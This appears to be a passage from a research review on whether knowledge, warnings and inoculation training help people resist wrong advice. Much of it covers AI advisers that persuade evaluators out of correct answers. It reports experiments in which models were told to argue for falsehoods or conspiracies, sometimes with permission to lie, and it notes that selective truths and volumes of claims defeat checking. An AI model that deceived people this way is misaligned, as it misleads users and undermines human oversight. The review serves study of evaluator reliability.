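The chart raised estimates by almost 20 points, but without a warning, the petition erased the whole gain. The general warning preserved about a third of the gain, and the detailed warning about two-thirds.

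The petition lowered estimates more among people who had just seen the chart. On its own it lowered them by 9 points, but people who saw both the chart and the petition gave estimates about 20 points lower than people who saw only the chart. One would expect this if people give up a figure they have just taken on trust more easily than an impression they have had for years. The difference could also arise simply because an estimate of 90% has further to fall than one of 72%.

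People who saw the chart and then the petition ended with about the same estimate they had started with, but their certainty in it rose by 0.62 on a seven-point scale. This happened even though the two claims they read contradicted each other and they had no way to check either.

Republicans moved more than Democrats in both directions. The chart alone raised Republicans' estimates by 23.0 points and Democrats' by 15.8. When the petition followed the chart, Republicans ended 8.0 points below where they began, and Democrats ended 0.6 points above. The groups were small, so these numbers are rough, but they fit poorly with the idea that people inclined to doubt a consensus are simply harder to move. Both warnings worked for Republicans as well as Democrats.

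The experiment measured what people thought scientists believe. Their own views about the climate barely changed, whichever messages they read, so the petition didn't stop anyone from believing in global warming. The link between the two beliefs still matters, because many of Shtulman's students said they would give up a scientific belief if their source did. According to *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), a video alleging a climate conspiracy and news reports that gave skeptics disproportionate space have also lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement in experiments.

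The 2017 experiment can't show that knowing how carbon dioxide traps heat would have protected people better than the warnings did, because no group learned any climate science. The warnings also repeated the message about scientific agreement, so some of their benefit may have come from repetition. Van der Linden and colleagues also didn't test how long the benefit lasted.

### Radiologists and a wrong score

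Radiologists know much more about mammograms than Wood's students knew about the environment, and they get constant practice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), as described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), tested whether this expertise protects them from an AI system's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which doctors use to record how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed it came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

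| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The most and least experienced radiologists were less than 3 points apart when the system's suggestion was right, but almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. Moderate experience helped very little even then.

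The experiment did not include ratings without a suggestion, so it can't show how many correct judgments the radiologists gave up. Some would have misread some of the images with wrong suggestions even on their own, and correct suggestions may have prevented errors on other images. A system that is wrong on 12 of 40 images would also be a poor product, and radiologists might learn to ignore it after a month of use.

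A wrong score also differs from an argument because it gives a conclusion without reasons, so the radiologist can only check it against the image. If she changes her rating, she has either deferred to the machine or looked again and seen something that isn't there. An adviser in a consultancy has to offer reasons. These might persuade someone who would have ignored a bare number, but a knowledgeable evaluator can also check them for flaws.

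*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) provides some evidence about why radiologists change their minds. Among residents (doctors in training) who revised a rating after seeing an AI system's output, some said they had noticed a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the system more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the system, so an AI's agreement can make a doctor more confident without giving her better grounds for the rating.

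*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment with another kind of scan, and its results are more encouraging for experts. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without the markings and 14 times with them. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions.

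This design includes unaided readings, so it comes closer to counting harmful reversals. But with nine readers at three levels of experience, a single unusually stubborn expert could account for much of the result. The markings may also have been easier to check than BI-RADS scores. A false marking points to a particular spot on an artery, where an expert can look and see a harmless fork in the vessel. A BI-RADS score sums up a whole image, which leaves more room for doubt.

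### Physicians and language models

Language models can give physicians a diagnosis with a fluent explanation, which makes them more like an adviser who argues. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested how they affect doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases. A model's lists of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but did not help specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the less experienced physicians lost much of that improvement.

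The specialists' lack of improvement could mean that they already knew what the model told them or that they discounted it. Experts can ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomized study of written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. Experiments that supply only wrong advice would not detect experts ignoring good advice.

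The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation that gave correct and wrong AI advice to 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (the figure probably refers to odds), while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. The review also cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often than others did. People deferred more when an answer was harder to check independently.

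The same review reports that showing users the reasons for a system's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce their deference and can occasionally increase their trust in a wrong recommendation. Researchers have studied explanations written by language models less. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly assessed whether a model's diagnoses were correct and neglected how its explanations influence the physician.

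How researchers count deference also affects their results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, classified a response as automation bias if it matched the AI system's incorrect suggestion. That definition includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone. Unless researchers subtract such cases, they will overstate how much wrong advice misleads people, probably most of all for beginners, who make more mistakes of their own.

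### How much error remains among experts

Knowledge protected Wood's students well against weak arguments and padding, but did little against strong arguments. It partly protected the radiologists against a wrong answer given without an argument. An AI adviser that can argue strongly for a false answer may therefore remove much of a knowledgeable evaluator's advantage over an ignorant one, unless she knows the particular fact that refutes the answer.

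When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still rated only 45.5% of images correctly, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced group. This gap would be much smaller in overall accuracy if wrong suggestions were rare. If a system's suggestions were wrong 5% of the time and radiologists responded to them as they did in the experiment, the very experienced group would be right on about 80.5% of all images and the inexperienced group on about 76.7%, a difference of less than 4 points.

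## Whether training in resistance improves judgment or only makes people harder to move

If even experts give way to wrong advice, developers might train evaluators to resist it. Such training is useful only if it helps evaluators tell good advice from bad. McGuire's experiments couldn't test this because every attack on participants' beliefs was meant to mislead.

Most experiments that can test discernment come from misinformation research. In these experiments, people rate a mix of true and false headlines or short claims, and discernment means how well they tell true from false.

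### Discernment and suspicion

Suppose a man reads 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and accepts 80 of the true claims and 40 of the false. After a training course, he accepts 60 of the true claims and 20 of the false. He makes 20 fewer errors on false claims but 20 more on true ones, so he still judges 140 of the 200 claims correctly. A researcher who tested him only on false claims would miss the new errors and call the course a success.

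Signal detection theory separates better judgment from greater resistance to persuasion. It assumes that each claim seems more or less true to the reader, who accepts it if it seems truer than some cutoff. True claims usually seem truer than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Training can reduce the overlap, which improves discernment, or it can raise the cutoff, which makes the reader more suspicious of everything. Response bias is a general tendency to judge claims true or to judge them false.

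A common measure of discernment is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim seems truer to the reader than a randomly chosen false one. Someone who guesses scores 0.5, and someone to whom the true claim always seems truer scores 1. The figures below assume that the impressions made by true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

| Reader | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference | AUC |
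|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credulous person | 95 | 71 | 24 | 0.78 |
| The man before training | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.78 |
| The man, if training made him more suspicious | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.78 |
| The man, if training improved his discernment | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.88 |

The first three readers are equally good at telling true from false and differ only in their cutoffs. If the credulous person became as cautious as the man was before training, the gap between the true and false claims they accept would still rise from 24 to 40. The psychologist Philip Higham warns that comparisons of average ratings can mislead researchers in the same way, by appearing to show better discernment when only the cutoff has moved. A score that subtracts a judge's harmful reversals from the beneficial ones also has this weakness if some judges change their minds much more readily than others.

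### The dispute over inoculation games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this method to five published studies of two online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news business and gains followers with six tactics, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers misinformation about COVID-19. Players rated true and fake news items on a seven-point scale before and after the game.

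The table gives most of their results, with effect sizes in standard deviations (*d*).

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Change in discernment (*d*) | Shift toward answering "false" (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 players | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| *Bad News*, 54 players | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
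| *Go Viral!*, 1,771 players | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Comparison group for the row above, 235 people | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

In every group that played, the shift toward disbelief was larger than the improvement in discernment. The only sizable improvement, among the 151 players of *Go Viral!*, was not much larger than that among people who hadn't played it. The largest study had only two true items, taken from real news events, and three fake ones written by the researchers, so its players may have been telling apart two styles of writing.

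Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games didn't improve discernment when the true and fake items were comparable. That may be slightly too strong. AUC rose at least slightly in seven of the eight groups of player ratings they analyzed, which is consistent with a small benefit that the smaller experiments couldn't detect. The shift toward disbelief also depended on the items. In one experiment, it was clear with one set of headlines and negligible with another.

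Later meta-analyses are more favorable. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined the results of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. Training improved discernment by 0.76 standard deviations and reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27. But Altay and Pfänder, who set out to reanalyze such research, point out that researchers usually measure discernment as the difference between ratings of true and false news. Some of the large improvement could therefore come from changes in suspicion.

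*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and reported that inoculation made misinformation less credible (*d* = −0.36) and real information more credible (*d* = 0.20). Greater suspicion would have made both less credible, so it cannot explain this result. However, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (2025) challenges the meta-analysis's methods.

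The most direct reply to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham uses their own method. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a Bayesian model that fits all the experiments together. It found that games and videos consistently improved discernment without increasing response bias.

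In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds this reply impressive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the research group that developed and promotes inoculation. Adding more of these experiments wouldn't correct a flaw they might all share, such as fake items with obvious warning signs that real misinformation lacks. He also cites a 2024 experiment by an independent team, in which training increased skepticism but not discernment.

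Based on the larger body of data, training probably improves judgment somewhat, at least on items that resemble those used in the training. It is less clear that the improvement would hold up against an AI adviser, which can leave out any warning sign that evaluators have learned to look for.

### Recognizing manipulation without recognizing falsehood

Inoculation often teaches people to spot techniques of persuasion rather than falsehoods. A true warning about a contaminated medicine may be frightening, and a false claim about hydroxychloroquine may be written in the calm language of a medical journal. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes five experiments in which training helped people notice emotional manipulation but didn't help them tell true content from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

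Chun, Durbin and colleagues tested training against one technique, the use of fake experts, on 3,007 Americans (*Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources, but fails to neutralize misinformation*). They gave half of the participants a text about how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to dispute the dangers of smoking. The text added that others were using the same tactic against the scientific consensus on climate change and genetically modified food.

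Participants then rated the accuracy of headlines. Those who had read the text rated all four headlines with fake experts as less accurate, by 0.13 to 0.15 points on a four-point scale. They rated none of the four headlines with real experts as more accurate, and they rated one as slightly less accurate. That headline reported that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered modified food safe. Chun and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken the laureates for another group speaking outside its field.

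That suspicion is partly reasonable, since a physicist isn't an expert on food. But people who learn to ask whether an expert is real can misjudge one if they don't know which experts study the question. The training still did some good overall. When people chose one of four climate headlines to read, the share who picked one with real experts rose from 63.6% to 73.4%.

Finally, everyone read a misleading petition about either the climate or modified food. The climate petition made beliefs about the climate less accurate by 0.087 points, and the food petition made beliefs about modified food less accurate by 0.115. Among people who had read the training text, the losses were 0.054 and 0.064. The training may therefore have prevented about 40% of the loss, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The experiment gives no good evidence that the training protected people, though it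 doesn't rule out a modest effect.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about persuasion without making them distrust everything persuasive. They used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. Their full briefing explained how common each group is and which groups tend to occur together. It also reminded readers that a claim isn't false just because it uses one of these strategies.

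In one experiment, 749 American adults each rated 7 true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider after the full briefing than with no briefing, a difference that could easily be chance. AUC, a measure of how well the ratings separated true claims from false ones, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was barely statistically significant. Average belief in true claims was almost exactly the same in every group, so the briefing didn't make people cynical.

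The benefit was mostly on unfamiliar claims, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. This is encouraging for evaluators who know little about a subject, since they need the most help. But more people dropped out of the longer briefings, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated. Participants also judged isolated claims, with no adviser to answer their doubts.

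The reminder made a large difference for one AI evaluator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Guo and colleagues taught it about the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims didn't fall. The gap between the two halved, from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. A developer who gives an evaluator only a list of warning signs could make its judgment worse.

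### Election rumors

Training can also target particular falsehoods, as McGuire's refutations did. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inoculation, or prebunking, on 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote refutations of rumors about either noncitizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on voter rolls. Some voters read an article and most talked to a chatbot that conveyed the same information, while a comparison group received material on a neutral topic.

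Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumors and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10. Agreement rose by about 0.19 points in the comparison group and fell by about 0.13 points among voters who had received the refutations. The refutations more than canceled the articles' effect, but both groups had started near 4.7, so most of the original belief remained.

The refutations also led to a 0.48-point drop in agreement with rumors on the topic they hadn't covered. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it could equally be a general reluctance to believe anything bad about elections. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same voters about true problems, such as a county that had left thousands of dead people on its rolls.

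The voters' confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points immediately after the refutations, so the training didn't make them more cynical about elections. But people who simply came to trust election officials more would also have more confidence in the result and believe the rumors less. The experiment shows that the refutations reduced belief in these false rumors, but it doesn't show that they improved anyone's discernment.

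### A warning that blocked the truth

An employer might skip such training and just warn evaluators that the AI system may be biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this kind of warning on 2,144 Americans. Each participant believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control has the benefits its supporters promise or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

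Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the political party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party. The conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who read no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who read the strongest one.

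ChatGPT was correcting participants' mistakes, so the warning led more of them to keep false beliefs. It reduced the share who completely abandoned their misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%, a drop of more than a third.

The warned participants wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, which might look like critical thinking to a supervisor reading the transcripts. They resembled the version of Cara who has a reply to everything, including good arguments.

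No participants heard ChatGPT defend a misconception, so the experiment can't show how many harmful reversals the same warning would prevent. If the warning reduced harmful and beneficial reversals in equal proportion, it would shrink both the gains of evaluators who usually benefit from listening and the losses of those who are usually misled. A warning improves judgment only if it makes people reject bad arguments more often than good ones, and knowing which party a chatbot favors gives them no way to distinguish the two.

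### How quickly protection fades

McGuire's students lost some of their protection within a week. In the election experiment, 4,385 of the voters answered the questions again about a week later, after the vote. The refutations' effect on the rumors they addressed shrank from 0.32 points to 0.20, while their effect on the other rumors barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.44. The increase in confidence in the election was no longer significant. In an earlier experiment with 4,293 voters, described in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), only the reduced belief in rumors lasted until a second survey about two weeks later.

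One study reports much longer-lasting results. van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, then asked some of them to identify the technique in a made-up headline. About 60% of those who had seen the video answered correctly, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%, so the advantage was as large as before.

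But these numbers are weak evidence about judgment. The quiz had one headline and two possible answers, and the headline was manipulative, so someone who had started seeing manipulation everywhere would have passed. Only about 1% of the users responded, and the second quiz probably reached different people from the first. Users were counted as having seen the video only if they watched at least half of it, which may have selected the more attentive ones.

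van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation often wears off, and they identify memory as a leading predictor of how fast. Training in a single technique may last longer than training in several because it is easier to remember, though it protects against less. This leaves a developer with an awkward choice, since an AI adviser can switch to a technique that the evaluator hasn't studied.

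Refresher sessions can make the effects of training last longer. Neuroscience News summarizes research in which people resisted misinformation for longer if they remembered their training better, and reminders designed to strengthen that memory prolonged the effect. It made little difference whether the original training was a text, a video or a game. Huang and colleagues likewise found stronger effects from several sessions than from one. But reminders may renew evaluators' suspicion as well as their skill, so a developer would need to retest them on true claims after each session.

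Practice with a helpful AI system may not improve people's own judgment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items with pictures were real or AI-generated. A chatbot discussed each item with them, using evidence from a web search to argue for the correct answer. Their accuracy was 21% higher with this help. But when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

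Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. Still, a month of hearing correct reasons did not measurably improve people's judgment of new items. The chatbot supplied the evidence each time, so participants never had to find it themselves.

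## AI systems arguing people out of correct answers

The chatbot in that month-long study always argued for the correct answer, but evaluators also need to keep a correct answer when an AI system argues for a wrong one. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, mainly to find out whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them.

### Five conversations with an adviser

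Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates (forwards). Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered each again afterwards.

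The adviser was usually an OpenAI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the correct answer in all four, a "mixed" adviser in two and an "unhelpful" adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how often participants switched answers.

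| Experiment | Participants | Feedback after each conversation | Fifth question | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | Helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | Helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% |
| 3 | 420 students | Half of them | The correct answer they were surest of | Conversation 42%, one-line hint 17% |
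| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | Yes | One they were very sure about, right or wrong | AI: helpful 90%, mixed 55%. Human: helpful 51%, mixed 45% |

In the first experiment, conversations that lasted just over a minute on average raised people's average confidence in their answers to the fifth question from 21% to 76%. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 51% to 47%.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, human advisers won 65% of the time when they defended the truth and 33% when they defended a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. An evaluator who is used to catching people defending falsehoods may therefore overestimate their ability to catch an AI system doing the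 same. However, the experiment was too small to show that the gap between truth and falsehood really differs between human advisers and the AI.

### The answers people were surest of

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether an evaluator can keep a correct answer. The adviser challenged the correct answer that each student was most sure of, so whenever it succeeded, a student gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95%. About half the students had a conversation with the adviser. The rest were told in a single message, without reasons, that the other answer was correct.

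The adviser's arguments persuaded students to give up their surest answer in 42% of the conversations, more than double the 17% for the bare hint. Jones and colleagues' formula for guessing predicts that only about 3% of people this confident would switch by chance, so some students who saw only the hint switched merely because an AI system contradicted them.

The results also depended on the adviser's track record and on whether students learned the correct answer after each question.

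| What students received | Switched after a helpful adviser | Switched after an unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row did no worse than one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance.

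With feedback, students learned to resist the unhelpful adviser but became more willing to believe the helpful one. The two conversation results average 44% with feedback and 43% without it, so feedback didn't make students harder to persuade overall. The helpful adviser had earned their trust, and trusting it was a mistake only because it argued for a falsehood in the fifth conversation.

Students who switched weren't necessarily unreasonable. Across these experiments, people were wrong 45% of the time even when they were at least 90% confident, so an adviser who had answered four out of four questions correctly looked more reliable than their own judgment. Hardwig might well have advised them to defer. But an evaluator who checks a capable AI system is in a similar position. They learn from experience that the system is usually right, and may then be least likely to question its rare wrong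 answers.

### Noticing a falsehood without distrusting the adviser

Evaluators often get no feedback, because developers need them most where nobody knows the correct answers. In principle, they could still judge an adviser's reliability from its arguments. Students in the second experiment seemed partly able to do this. When the adviser disagreed with them in their first conversation, 88% switched if it was defending the truth and 54% switched if it was defending a falsehood.

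But this didn't make them warier later. After four conversations with an adviser that had always been wrong, 89% still let it change their answer in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

Even people who know that an adviser is unreliable may follow its advice. In the first experiment, where students did get feedback, they rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. An evaluator who mistakes deception for honest error may not be cautious enough.

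Nobody paid these participants for correct answers, so they may not have tried very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did pay for correct answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which used a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader argued for either the correct answer or the wrong one, chosen at random.

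| Persuader | Correct when it defended the right answer | Correct when it defended the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time. People working alone got about 30% of answers wrong, so Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, which is a little over a fifth of the answers people would otherwise have got right. Its honest arguments corrected about two-fifths of the answers people would have got wrong on their own.

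Quiz takers showed some discernment, since they moved toward the truth about twice as readily as toward falsehood. Their scores still didn't improve overall, because they started with more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions, people scored 75.3% alone and an average of 70.7% with the persuader.

Quiz takers also grew more wary of Claude as the quiz went on. Their agreement with its false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their agreement with its true answers didn't fall significantly. The drop was sharper among people who had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it. They agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

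Some of that difference may arise because people who resist once are generally harder to persuade. But the same experience with a human persuader had almost no effect (59.1% compared with 60.0%), which counts against that explanation. People may therefore be able to use an answer they know well to judge an adviser on questions they know less about. The students in Jones and colleagues' study did not do this without feedback, perhaps because they had fewer conversations or less reason to care.

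### When the truth has an advantage

In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident at the start were harder to persuade. But this effect was much stronger when their initial answer was correct. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with a participant and the adviser's track record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. From these, they estimated how often people at different levels of confidence would switch answers.

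| Initial confidence | Correct people who switch to the wrong answer | Wrong people who switch to the correct answer | Approximate truth advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% | 1 |
| 90% | 60% | 77% | 17 |

People who were half sure moved toward a falsehood as readily as toward the truth, so listening to the adviser didn't help them tell the two apart. Confident people did better, but the adviser would still talk most people out of a correct answer they were 90% sure of.

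Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, similarly found that AI could raise unsure people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it. Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version produced almost the same results in the second experiment, with a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9.

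Large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. But people thought the arguments for the conspiracy theories were stronger and contained more new information. People who hadn't heard these arguments before probably hadn't heard the replies either.

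The average shift in belief is also a poor guide to how any particular evaluator will respond. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to re-rate a debatable claim after each message from an AI system. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot early in the conversation and then partly reversed the change. A modest average shift could therefore come from a minority of people who change their minds completely.

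Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could reverse this effect. They told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This suggests that correction can work, but it doesn't show that people had learned to judge the arguments, because the result would be the same if they simply believed whoever spoke last. An evaluator at work may also never find out that an adviser misled them.

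In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.2 points when it argued against the theories, but raised belief by only 4.8 when it argued for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support a theory, it did not really do so, and often argued against the theory as it presented the facts. Even when it did support the theory, it was about two-thirds less effective than the standard model without the instruction.

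An AI system can also mislead people with true statements by choosing which facts to mention and leaving out their context. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. An evaluator who confirms that every claim is true could still reach the wrong conclusion, unless they know what the system has left out. A developer who suspects that the system is trying to deceive its overseers also can't rely on this instruction, because the system might ignore it.

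### More claims than a listener can check

Much of an AI system's persuasiveness seems to come from factual claims, whichever side it takes. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments on reducing conspiracy beliefs, with 2,193 American participants. The AI system's arguments worked about as well when people knew it was trying to persuade them, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. The arguments became much less effective only when the researchers told the system to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

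In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain and counted the checkable factual claims the models made. Across different styles of argument, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

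Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness increased. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate.

The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from their false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than before. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that listeners gave false claims about as much credit as true ones, as one would expect if they couldn't tell the two apart.

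The woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim would have the same difficulty. If an adviser gives her 22 facts about trials, doses and death rates, and seven are wrong, she can't tell which. She might look up one or two, but even if she finds an error, the 20 or so she hasn't checked still seem to support the same conclusion. A pharmacologist doesn't have to check them all, because she knows the randomized trials outweigh most of what the adviser could say about individual hospitals.

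Listeners may have a growing number of claims to check. *The levers of political persuasion* reported an average of 0.70 checkable claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions with a newer model and counted 2.01. The newer model is the most likely reason for the increase, although this wasn't a controlled comparison.

Speed and length also help AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and spent a minute and a half on each. The AI systems replied with 294 words almost immediately and persuaded people more, even after the debaters had practiced against them. Limiting an AI system to human length and speed eliminated its 4.1-point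 advantage over the coached debaters.

In the same research, the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This fits the idea that knowledge helps people deal with a large number of claims, but the difference is small. The issues were also political, so people who changed their opinion were not necessarily making a mistake.

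An adviser doesn't need to make many claims, however. Jones and colleagues told theirs to keep each message under about 300 characters, and it still argued people out of the correct answers they were surest of in 42% of conversations. On a narrow question, one plausible explanation may be enough if the listener has no reply.

### Whether confidence stands for reasons

Jones and colleagues found that confidence protects correct answers. This would support Plato and Mill if confident people were the ones with good reasons, but the participants' confidence was a poor guide to what they knew. In a preliminary study, 90 students had an average confidence of 64% but answered only 47% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Jones and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. In the experiments, even answers given with at least 90% confidence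 were right only 55% of the time.

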